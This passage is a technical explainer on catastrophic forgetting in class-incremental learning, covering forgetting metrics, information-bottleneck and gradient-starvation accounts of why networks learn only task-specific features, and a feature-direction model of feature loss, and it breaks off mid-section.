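# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning and the bias of learned features towards the current task

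## What goes wrong when classes are learned in sequence?

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier, quickly and often almost completely, when it is trained on new material. It is especially severe in class-incremental learning, where a classifier learns groups of classes one after another and then has to assign each input to one of all the classes seen so far, without being told which group the input belongs to. A network that learned cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, will typically label most cats as cows or horses.

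In industry, the usual workaround is to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024). This is expensive, and it is impossible when the old data are gone. Masana, Liu and colleagues (*Class-incremental learning*, 2020) give the example of health applications, where the law can forbid long-term storage of patients' data.

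One explanation for the failure is that in each round of training, the network learns only the features needed for that round's classes. To judge this explanation, we need to know what a feature is and where in a network it can be missing.

### The parts of a classifier

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The feature extractor, a stack of many layers, turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $f(x)$, its features. Nobody designs these features by hand; training finds them. The head is a single linear layer on top. It holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a score for that class,

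$$o_c = w_c \cdot f(x).$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}.$$

The standard measure of how wrong the network is during training is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Training changes the weights of both parts in small steps that lower this loss over the training images.

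The head's only input is $f(x)$, so if a cat image and a cow image produce the same feature vector, no head weights can separate them. The loss depends only on differences between the scores in the softmax sum. If a class has no training images, raising its score never lowers the loss.

### The setting in symbols

The data arrive as a sequence of tasks. Task $t$ consists of a set of classes $C_t$ and their training data $D_t$, and no two tasks share a class ($C_i \cap C_j = \emptyset$ for $i \neq j$). During round $t$ the network trains only on $D_t$, though some versions of the setting also allow a replay buffer, a small store of old examples. After round $t$ the network is tested on images from all classes seen so far, $C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_t$. One head covers all of these classes, and the test images have no task labels.

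van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, set this apart from two easier-looking relatives. Their illustration uses handwritten digits, split into pairs such as 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. In task-incremental learning the test supplies the pair, and the network only has to decide between its two digits. In domain-incremental learning the pair is unknown but also unnecessary, because every task has the same possible answers, for instance "even" or "odd". Class-incremental learning requires the digit itself, out of all ten. Written as functions, with $X$ for inputs, $T$ for task labels and $Y$ for the labels inside a task, the three are $X \times T \to Y$, $X \to Y$ and $X \to T \times Y$. The task label moves from the input of the function to its output.

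The same three authors ran all three versions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which they split into ten tasks of ten classes. They compared fine-tuning, which continues training on each new task without any measure against forgetting, with joint training on the data of all tasks at once. The figures are final test accuracies in per cent.

| Scenario | Possible answers for a test image | Fine-tuning | Joint training |
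|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | the 10 classes of a known task | 61.4 | 78.8 |
| Domain-incremental | 10 labels that all tasks share | 18.4 | 46.9 |
| Class-incremental | all 100 classes | 7.7 | 49.8 |

The class-incremental row has by far the largest gap relative to joint training. This gap arose even though the network's early layers could not forget anything. These convolutional layers were pretrained on a related dataset and then frozen, so only the later layers of the feature extractor and the head could change.

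Class-incremental learning can be split into two subproblems. For a class $c$ in task $t$,

$$p(c \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, t),$$

so the network has to place the image in the right task and then pick the right class within it. Placing the image in the right task is often the harder half, according to van de Ven and colleagues' 2024 chapter. The two halves can also call for different features. A within-task feature separates classes that belong to the same task, such as cats and dogs. A cross-task feature separates classes from different tasks, such as cats and cows, which never appear together in the training data. One feature can of course do both jobs, but nothing guarantees it.

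### From addition facts to image classifiers

Researchers at first expected new learning to interfere only mildly with old learning. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues conjectured that the many small weight changes made to learn new material would mostly cancel out in their effect on old material.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) reports that within one to five passes over the new facts, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more passes they were at 1%, and by fifteen passes at zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, which is why the networks' forgetting was called "catastrophic".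 Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reported the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another. He also found that the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones did not improve steadily with learning, and sometimes got worse.

French attributes forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both sets of material when training mixes them, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. Weights that solve the whole problem exist, but training on one set after the other does not reach them.

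In 2013 two groups showed that the then-new deep networks forget in the same way. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) gave the class-incremental version of the problem much of its present form for deep image classifiers. It set three requirements for a method: it should learn from a stream in which different classes appear at different times, provide at any moment a competitive classifier for all classes seen so far, and keep its memory and computation bounded or growing very slowly. The last requirement rules out the trivial solution of storing all the data and retraining.

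Earlier methods that met these demands relied on fixed features. iCaRL learned the features and classifier together, which creates a problem that doesn't arise with fixed features. The head's weight vectors $w_c$ fit the features from when the head was trained. If later training changes the feature extractor but not $w_c$, the score $w_c \cdot f(x)$ can rise or fall.

### Benchmarks and reference points

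Most experiments since then use two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 500 training and 100 test images per class, each only 32 by 32 pixels, and is usually split into ten tasks of ten classes or twenty tasks of five. ImageNet is larger and more realistic, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs. Training on all of it takes a lot of computation, so many experiments use a subset of 100 classes. A common variant puts half of all classes into the first task and divides the rest among small later ones. Masana and colleagues found that methods generally do better with this split, probably because a broad first task produces more diverse features, so its results are not comparable with those from equal splits.

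Fine-tuning is the lower reference point and joint training the upper one. In Masana and colleagues' ten-task run on CIFAR-100, a fine-tuned network began at 80.7% accuracy on the first ten classes and ended at 7.9% on all hundred. A variant that did not update the head's weights for old classes and computed the softmax over only the current task's classes ended at 10.1%. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 9.1% for fine-tuning after ten tasks and 4.8% after twenty.

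These numbers mean that fine-tuning produces a network that can classify almost nothing but the latest task. On a hundred classes, a network that gets 90% of the last ten classes right and every older image wrong scores 9%. If the last task has only five classes, such a network can score at most 5%.

### Average accuracy and forgetting

The final percentage hides how a network got there, so the field also tracks each task separately. Write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$. Here is an invented run with three tasks of ten classes each:

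| | Task 1 images | Task 2 images | Task 3 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After task 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | |
| After task 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

Average accuracy after task $k$ is the mean of row $k$:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}.$$

For the last row this gives (0.30 + 0.45 + 0.84) / 3 = 0.53. Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, use it for the mean of this value over all stages of training, which here is (0.90 + 0.725 + 0.53) / 3, or about 0.72. The second number is always higher when accuracy falls over time, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which one each reports.

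The classic forgetting measure comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. For each earlier task it takes the best accuracy the network ever had on that task and subtracts the present one:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \left( \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j} \right),$$

where the maximum runs over the rounds in which the network had already met task $j$. In the invented run, task 1 has lost 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and task 2 has lost 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40, so $F_3$ is 0.50. The reason for taking the best earlier value, and not simply the one right after the task, is that later training sometimes helps an old task. If accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and then down through 0.6 to 0.5, the network has lost 0.3 from its peak, while a comparison with the starting value shows only 0.2. The measure has since spread well beyond image classifiers: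 *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) applies a version of it to the memory of language-model systems.

Neither average accuracy nor the forgetting score is enough alone. A network that learns task 1 perfectly and then stops changing has the same two-task average as one that learns task 2 perfectly and loses task 1 entirely. The first network also has a forgetting score of zero. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added a measure called intransigence, the gap in accuracy on the newest task between a jointly trained reference network and the incremental one. Measuring forgetting in percentage points can also mislead. As *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out, a ten-point fall from 90% to 80% removes a ninth of the original accuracy, while one from 30% to 20% removes a third.

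### A harder question is not a worse memory

The forgetting measure has a more serious problem in the class-incremental setting. In the invented run, a test image has ten possible labels after task 1 and thirty after task 3. Some images that were easy to classify among ten classes will be hard to classify among thirty, and this alone will lower the accuracy on task 1.

In the CIFAR-100 comparison, joint training reached 78.8% accuracy when the task was known and 49.8% when all 100 classes were candidates. Neither network had learned anything in sequence, so none of this 29-point difference is forgetting. Masana and colleagues regard the forgetting measure as designed for the task-incremental setting. They concluded that it is less useful for class-incremental learning and relied on average accuracy instead. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature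 Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) avoids the confound by always scoring a task's images against only that task's classes. A cumulative forgetting measure also avoids it, by keeping the set of candidate classes fixed while still including confusions between tasks.

Suppose that in the invented run a jointly trained network scores 0.70 on the task 1 images with all thirty classes as candidates. Then roughly 0.20 of the 0.60 drop comes from the difficulty of choosing among all thirty classes. This estimate is rough because the joint network also has features learned from all thirty classes at once, which the sequential network could not acquire. The remaining 0.40 or so comes from training in sequence, but accuracy figures alone do not show how. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) distinguishes forgetting, understood as a loss of learned information, from success on a task. A network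 can lose information without an immediate drop in its score, and its score can also drop without a loss of information.

### Three ways to mistake a cat for a cow

The network that learned cats and dogs in task 1, and cows and horses in task 2, now labels a cat as a cow. At least three different failures could cause this mistake.

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs in one round of training and cows from horses in another. Having paws or hooves would distinguish a cat from a cow, but cats and dogs both have paws, and cows and horses both have hooves. The network may never learn this feature because it doesn't help in either round.

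The network may also have learned a suitable feature and then lost it. Cats have vertical slit pupils and dogs have round ones, so the network could well learn a feature for slit pupils in task 1, and that feature would also separate cats from cows. But it doesn't help tell cows from horses, and training on task 2 may overwrite it. This is feature forgetting, in which later training erases information that the feature extractor had encoded.

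In the remaining case, the feature for slit pupils is still there, but the head no longer uses it correctly. The extractor may now represent the feature along a different direction in feature space, one to which the old weight vector for "cat" doesn't respond. Or the head may give high scores to cows and horses whatever the image, which is known as task-recency bias. Both are forms of readout misalignment, and a better head would fix them without any change to the features, though it wouldn't help in the other two cases. Protecting old weights during task 2 could preserve the slit-pupil feature, but not the paw-and-hoof feature, because the network never learned it.

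The standard tool for telling these cases apart is the linear probe. The experimenter freezes the feature extractor, replaces the head with a new linear one trained on labelled images of the classes in question (here, cats and cows together), and measures its accuracy on held-out images. The probe serves only as a measurement, because it uses old data that the network could not have had during task 2.

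A single probe at the end of training can separate misreading from the other two failures, but telling those two apart requires copies of the extractor saved after earlier tasks. Suppose a probe on an extractor with random weights classifies 60% of cats and cows correctly. This is a fairer baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, because even random features carry some information. If a probe scores 95% on the copy saved after task 1 and 60% on the copy saved after task 2, the network had a useful feature and lost it. A score near 60% on both copies suggests that the feature never formed. If both copies give 95% but the network's own head still classifies the cats as cows, the information is present and the head misreads it.

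Even before deep learning, researchers tested whether networks retained knowledge that their answers no longer showed. French describes a "savings" test that Hetherington and Seidenberg adapted from the study of human memory. They measured how long a network took to relearn material it had apparently lost. Often it relearned very quickly, which suggested that much of the old knowledge had survived. Later work showed that catastrophic forgetting sometimes causes a more complete loss.

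A linear probe detects only information that a linear head can use, so a low score does not prove that the information has vanished from the network. The result also depends on which classes the probe includes. Hess and colleagues probed each task separately, which tests whether the features still separate classes within a task, such as cats and dogs. A probe like this can score perfectly even if the features do not separate cats from cows, which belong to a different task. Testing for cross-task features requires training the probe on images from both tasks.

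## Why would a network learn only what the current task needs?

Between 2021 and 2023, two research groups, one working on images and the other on text, developed the idea that each round of training produces only the features its own classes require. They explain the cause differently and use different names for the effect.

### Four versions of the account

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Prototype Augmentation and Self-Supervision for Incremental Learning*, called the problem task-level overfitting. Ordinary overfitting hurts performance on new images of the classes the network trained on, while task-level overfitting hurts performance on new classes. The network learns features that separate the current classes and discards directions in feature space that separate them poorly but might have helped with later ones. This may do no harm if the network has only one task, but in class-incremental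 learning each task starts from the weights learned on the previous one. Zhu and colleagues argue that if those weights encode only narrow features, they have to change more to accommodate new classes, and larger changes cause more forgetting.

Later that year, the same group introduced the term "representation bias" in *Class-Incremental Learning via Dual Augmentation* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) to describe a dilemma. If the feature extractor is fixed after learning the old classes, its features survive but transfer badly to new classes. If it keeps training, its features no longer suit the old classes. In both cases, old and new classes overlap in feature space. The second half of the dilemma is feature forgetting, so the term covers both features that never formed and features that later training erased. The group's later paper *PASS++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps this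 broad meaning, and its example is of a feature that is learned and then lost. A network can tell sofas from chairs by their legs, but if the next task is to tell chairs from desks, the "leg" feature is no longer useful and the network forgets it.

*Learning Robust Representations for Continual Relation Extraction via Adversarial Class Augmentation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that read a sentence with two marked entities and state how the two are related. Wang and colleagues doubt that such networks ever learn the old relations properly, whereas earlier work had assumed that they learn them properly and then lose them. If "child" is the only family relation in task 1, a network can recognise it by a shortcut, such as checking that both entities are people. The shortcut fails when a later task adds "father", which also relates two people.

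Wang and colleagues ran two replay methods on 50 different task orders and recorded every case in which an old relation's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by more than ten points after a new task. On one of their two datasets, 92% of these drops for one method and 88% for the other occurred when the new task contained at least one of the five relations most similar to the one whose score fell. With ten tasks in random order, a given task would contain at least one of those five only about 40% of the time. This pattern is consistent with the shortcut explanation, but also with a network that has adequate features and a head that confuses neighbouring classes. However, a retrieval test that bypasses the head suggested that the features were at fault.

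*InfoCL* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then expressed the idea mathematically. It uses "representation bias" more narrowly than the image group does, to mean that the features learned in each task are enough for that task but may not be enough for all the classes together. It treats damage to those features from later training as a separate problem, called corruption. The narrower sense is more useful for telling the possible failures apart, because it identifies the case in which the network finishes a task without learning a feature that the final test will need.

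### From one task to all classes

The argument rests on mutual information. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures uncertainty about $Y$: one bit for a fair coin, two bits for a choice among four equally likely classes. $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $Z$ is known. The mutual information is the difference,

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ its class and $Z = f(X)$ its features. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, looks for the features that minimise

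$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term measures how much information the features retain about the input, the second measures how much they carry about the class, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two.

Features $Z$ computed from an input $X$ cannot contain more information about the class $Y$ than the input does, so $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$. Features that reach this bound are called sufficient, and the sufficient features that retain the least information about the input are called minimal. Achille and Soatto (2017) explain in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement* that the information bottleneck generalises minimal sufficiency, an older idea from statistics, by allowing a trade-off between sufficiency and simplicity.

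Song and colleagues assume that a network trained on task $i$ ends up with minimal sufficient features for that task:

$$Z_i = \arg\min_{Z_i} I(X_i;Z_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(Z_i;Y_i) = I(X_i;Y_i).$$

Here $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the inputs and classes of task $i$ alone. The final test requires sufficiency for all classes, $I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$, and solving each task separately does not guarantee it. Minimising $I(X_i;Z_i)$ removes whatever fails to help with the classes of task $i$, including things that matter for the whole set. The combined features may then fall short:

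$$I(Z;Y) < I(X;Y).$$

When two similar classes belong to different tasks, the network never trains on them together, so the features that distinguish the first class from others in its task may not distinguish it from the second. When the network later learns the second class, its accuracy on the first drops.

A short calculation gives the size of the shortfall. Suppose that one feature extractor is sufficient for every task, so that later training has erased nothing of use within a task. Write $T$ for the task an input belongs to. Each class belongs to exactly one task, so knowing $Y$ also settles $T$, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

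$$I(Z;Y) = I(Z;T) + I(Z;Y \mid T), \qquad I(X;Y) = I(X;T) + I(X;Y \mid T).$$

Sufficiency within every task makes the two last terms equal. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$I(X;Y) - I(Z;Y) = I(X;T) - I(Z;T).$$

The missing information is therefore exactly the information about which task the input comes from. This matches the earlier division between placing an image in the right task and picking the right class within it. Song and colleagues can say only that the features "may be" insufficient, because sufficiency within tasks does not constrain $I(Z;T)$, which could be zero or as large as the input allows.

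### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose that task 1 is to tell red squares from blue squares, task 2 is to tell red circles from blue circles, and all four classes are equally common. Colour provides one bit, which is enough to solve each task perfectly, but telling all four classes apart takes two bits. A network whose features contain only colour cannot tell a square from a circle of the same colour, so its accuracy on the four-class problem cannot exceed 50%.

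After fine-tuning on task 2, the head would most likely label every red image "red circle" and every blue image "blue circle". Accuracy on task 1 would fall from 100% to 0%, the worst possible forgetting score, even though the network had lost no features. A linear probe trained on all four classes would score 50% both before and after task 2.

The network had no information about shape to discard in task 1, because every image shows a square. Shape is therefore constant and has zero entropy, so features that include it retain no more bits about the task 1 images than features that leave it out. The compression term $I(X_1;Z_1)$ is the same in both cases.

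A cue can also vary within a task without helping to solve it. Suppose half of the squares of each colour are striped and all circles are plain. Stripes don't help with task 1, but they help separate squares from circles in the four-class test, where a striped image must be a square and a plain one is a circle two times out of three.

| What the features contain | Bits about task 1 images | Bits about the task 1 class | Bits about the four classes | Best four-class accuracy |
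|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Colour and texture | 2 | 1 | 1.31 | 75% |
| Colour and shape | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |

Minimising the bottleneck objective on task 1 rules out the second row, because encoding texture adds a bit of information without improving prediction. It doesn't favour the first row over the third, or the reverse. The compression argument therefore explains why texture, which varies and is irrelevant, is lost, but not why shape is absent.

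The simpler explanation for shape is that training doesn't reward learning it. A feature with the same value on every image of a task adds a fixed amount to each class's score, which the head could do equally well with a constant offset. Training therefore doesn't push the network to build a shape detector or to remove an existing one. Paws are a constant cue like this for cats and dogs. Coat length is more like the stripes, because it varies within both species and doesn't tell them apart, but it would still help to tell a long-haired cat from a short-haired cow.

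### Do networks compress at all?

Even for texture, the derivation depends on an $I(X;Z)$ term, which has no counterpart in the standard cross-entropy loss. A network trained with this loss alone approaches minimal features only if something else in training removes information.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked a small network during training and saw its layers gain information about both the input and the class in a short first phase, then lose information about the input in a longer second phase. They attributed the second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which computes each step from a small random sample of the data.

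Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result and then changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. The original network used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and +1. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the information about the input only rose. The tanh network still compressed when they computed each training step from the full dataset, so randomness in the steps wasn't the cause.

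They traced the effect to how mutual information was measured. The 2017 study had estimated it by sorting each neuron's output into 30 bins. As the weights of a tanh neuron grow, its outputs pile up near −1 and +1, so nearly all of them land in the two end bins and the estimate drops towards one bit. Without binning or added noise, the true mutual information between a continuous input and a deterministic layer is generally infinite.

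Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the binned estimates in earlier studies had measured how closely the feature vectors of same-class inputs cluster. They added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the information finite and, at low noise levels, hardly affected accuracy on handwritten digits. The information fell as the vectors within a class moved closer together and the noise blurred them into one another.

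Later work has not settled when compression occurs. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that ReLU networks compress with some initial weights but not others. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study in which networks compressed when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but not with plain cross-entropy. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) calls the results inconsistent. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines compression and finds it with every activation function tested, but under the standard definition, the same networks compress only with tanh.

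The most recent results cast doubt on the idea that networks have a general tendency to compress. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how well each layer's input can be reconstructed from its output in nine image networks. How much information a layer loses depends strongly on how many dimensions of variation it must fit into its outputs. The effect of training, compared with random weights, differed between architectures. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) compared about 500 trained models and found that low mutual information does not reliably accompany tight class clusters, since noise can also lower mutual information. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence about which cues a network has dropped.

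This removes some of the support for InfoCL's derivation. Song and colleagues call compression essential for generalisation, but Saxe and colleagues trained networks that generalised well without it. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks with binary activations, where mutual information is finite without added noise, and also concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation.

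The account requires only the loss of particular cues, though, not compression of the input as a whole, and Saxe and colleagues' own results support this. They trained a linear network on data with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The layer's total information about the input never went through a compression phase, but its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then shrank while the network was still fitting the relevant ones. The account predicts the same pattern for the stripes. However, the calculation assumes added noise, and a linear network is very different from an image classifier.

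### Why learning slows once the classes are apart

A second line of explanation needs no bottleneck. For the cross-entropy loss $L$, the gradient with respect to the score of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_c} = p(c \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[c = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, and probability $q$ on the correct one, the gradient that reaches the features is

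$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)} = (1-q)\,(w_{\text{other}} - w_y).$$

The gradient that reaches the feature extractor from this image is scaled by $1-q$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99. If colour alone has raised $q$ to 0.99, the gradient for learning a second cue that would also separate the classes is one fiftieth of what it would have been at the start, for the same head weights.

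*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one of its experiments, the brightness of the training images revealed whether they showed a cat or a dog. Whiskers and the animal's outline were still visible, but the network's performance on unmodified images showed that it had not learned them properly.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues produced the effect with two classes of points in a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network separated them using only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

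They also proved a version of the effect. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features in the training data, with $s_1 > s_2$, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so making the stronger feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weaker one. The proof covers two classes and two features that overlap across training examples, in networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their weights. Experiments on ordinary networks suggest that the effect extends further.

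Which feature a network learns depends partly on how simple the feature is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that stacked a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, so either half revealed the class. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles hardly changed it. In some of their artificial datasets, simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the simplest predictive feature, was so strong that networks preferred a simple feature to a complex one that predicted the class better.

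Gradient starvation and simplicity bias concern cues that are useful but redundant. The squares and circles included no such cues. A cue that duplicates colour within a task adds no bits to the features, so compression cannot explain why the network fails to learn it, but a fading gradient can. For example, slit pupils distinguish cats from both dogs and cows, but if muzzle shape already separates cats from dogs, the network may never learn to detect the pupils. The shortcut in Wang and colleagues' "child" example works the same way, because the wording of the sentence adds little once the entity types identify the relation.

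Training usually continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, and the features keep changing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that in this phase the feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point, their mean. They called the process neural collapse. A common measure of it is

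$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread of the class means themselves, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure approaches zero as the classes contract. The class means, meanwhile, become equally far apart from one another.

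If collapse were complete, striped and plain red squares would have identical features, with no information about texture. Complete collapse would not determine the features of red circles, which were not in the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of test images don't collapse in the same way, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images was associated with worse transfer to other tasks. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) extends the theory to sequences of tasks, where even small replay buffers kept the features of old classes separable.

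If features narrow late in training, those from an earlier stage should transfer better. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that simplicity bias grows stronger in the later stages of training for one family of datasets. Their experiments on images supported the idea that features from the middle of training transfer better. Song and colleagues assume the same about early features, on information-theoretic grounds.

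### What the features still contain

Shah and colleagues' shuffling test shows which cues a network's answers depend on, but the features may also contain cues that don't affect those answers.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with images that varied independently in shape, colour and texture. They trained networks to classify one of these properties, then used linear probes to decode the other two. Training made the irrelevant properties harder to decode than in an untrained network, but the probes still performed above chance. In a second experiment, two properties each predicted the class perfectly, yet the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and the less favoured property sometimes became harder to decode than before training.

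The order of preference matched how easily a probe could read each property from an untrained network. Colour came first, and in one architecture a probe could read it perfectly from the last convolutional layer before any training. In a related set of images showing large letters made of small ones, a probe on an untrained network identified the large letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A real network would probably respond to some degree from the start even to a cue that training doesn't reward, like the shape in task 1, so the 50% ceiling for the squares and circles is a worst case.

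*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) gives the strongest evidence against the idea that a network keeps only what its labels require. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five merged labels until neural collapse set in. The merged labels did not require the network to tell an airplane from a dog, yet the features within each of the five clusters still formed two smaller clusters. Yang and colleagues found these with an automatic clustering method, used them as labels for a linear probe, and recovered the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes over the training data.

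This refutes the strong form of the account, in which a trained network's features contain nothing beyond the label, but it is weaker evidence against the weaker form. To give airplanes and dogs the same label, the network had to distinguish dogs from cats and airplanes from ships. These distinctions rely on quite different cues, so training encouraged it to learn both sets. All ten classes were also present throughout training, whereas in class-incremental learning, a network that learns cats and dogs first is not yet trained to distinguish them from cows.

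## What happens to a feature the new task does not use?

A feature learned during task 1 can still be lost during task 2, though the reason isn't obvious when the new task doesn't use it. In the furniture example, the "leg" feature doesn't help the network tell chairs from desks, so it might simply stay unchanged while the network learns that task.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out when training damages a feature the new task does not use. Much depends on whether the feature still responds to the new task's images. Chairs and desks both have legs, so the leg feature stays active while the network learns to tell them apart, and training can change it. Cows and horses have horizontal pupils, so a feature for vertical slit pupils would stay inactive while the network learned to distinguish those animals. In Masip and colleagues' basic model,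 this inactivity is enough to protect the feature.

### Features as directions

The model assumes that a layer encodes each feature as a direction in its activation space. Let $\phi_i$ be the vector for feature $i$, and let $s_i(x)$ be how strongly the feature is present in image $x$. The layer's output is then the sum

$$f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\, \phi_i.$$

The direction of $\phi_i$ distinguishes the feature from others, and its length determines how strongly the layer encodes it. A feature in this sense usually involves many neurons, and one neuron usually contributes to many features.

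A layer with $m$ neurons can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how networks can represent more than $m$ features by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, a strategy called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

Masip and colleagues measure this cost with allocated capacity, for which Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give the formula

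$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}.$$

Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. Two features with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a capacity of 1. If the second vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead, both capacities fall to 1 / (1 + 0.36), or about 0.74.

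Scherlis and colleagues also worked out how a small network should divide its capacity to minimise its loss. The most important features get a full dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. In class-incremental learning, importance depends only on the current task. This suggests another reason why a cross-task feature may never form. If a layer is short of dimensions, a cue that contributes little to the current task may get no capacity.

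### Overlap, fading and misalignment

Later training can rotate a feature's vector or change its length. If the vector rotates towards another, the two overlap more and both features lose capacity. If it shrinks, which Masip and colleagues call fading, the feature loses capacity to those it overlaps with. For example, if two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), halving the first vector lowers that feature's capacity from 0.74 to 0.41. If the two vectors were perpendicular, the fading feature would keep a capacity of 1 until its vector shrank to zero.

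Either change can also cause readout misalignment, in the next layer as well as in the head. The old weights then pick up a signal that is weaker, stronger or mixed with something else, even if the feature's capacity is unchanged.

Overlap and fading thus correspond roughly to feature forgetting. The claim by Masip and colleagues that later layers cannot recover lost capacity is too strong. In the earlier example of overlapping vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a readout vector of (1, −0.75) has a dot product of exactly 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so a linear head can still read the first feature perfectly, even though its capacity is 0.74. Such a correction cannot work for every feature at once when there are more features than dimensions. A fall in capacity therefore suggests that information may be harder to read, but doesn't prove that it is gone.

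### How one training step moves a feature

To find out what gradient descent does to the vectors, Masip and colleagues use what they call the feature-reader model. It has one layer of features and a readout vector $w$ (their term is "probe"), and it predicts a label $y$ as

$$\hat{y}(x) = w \cdot f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\,(w \cdot \phi_i).$$

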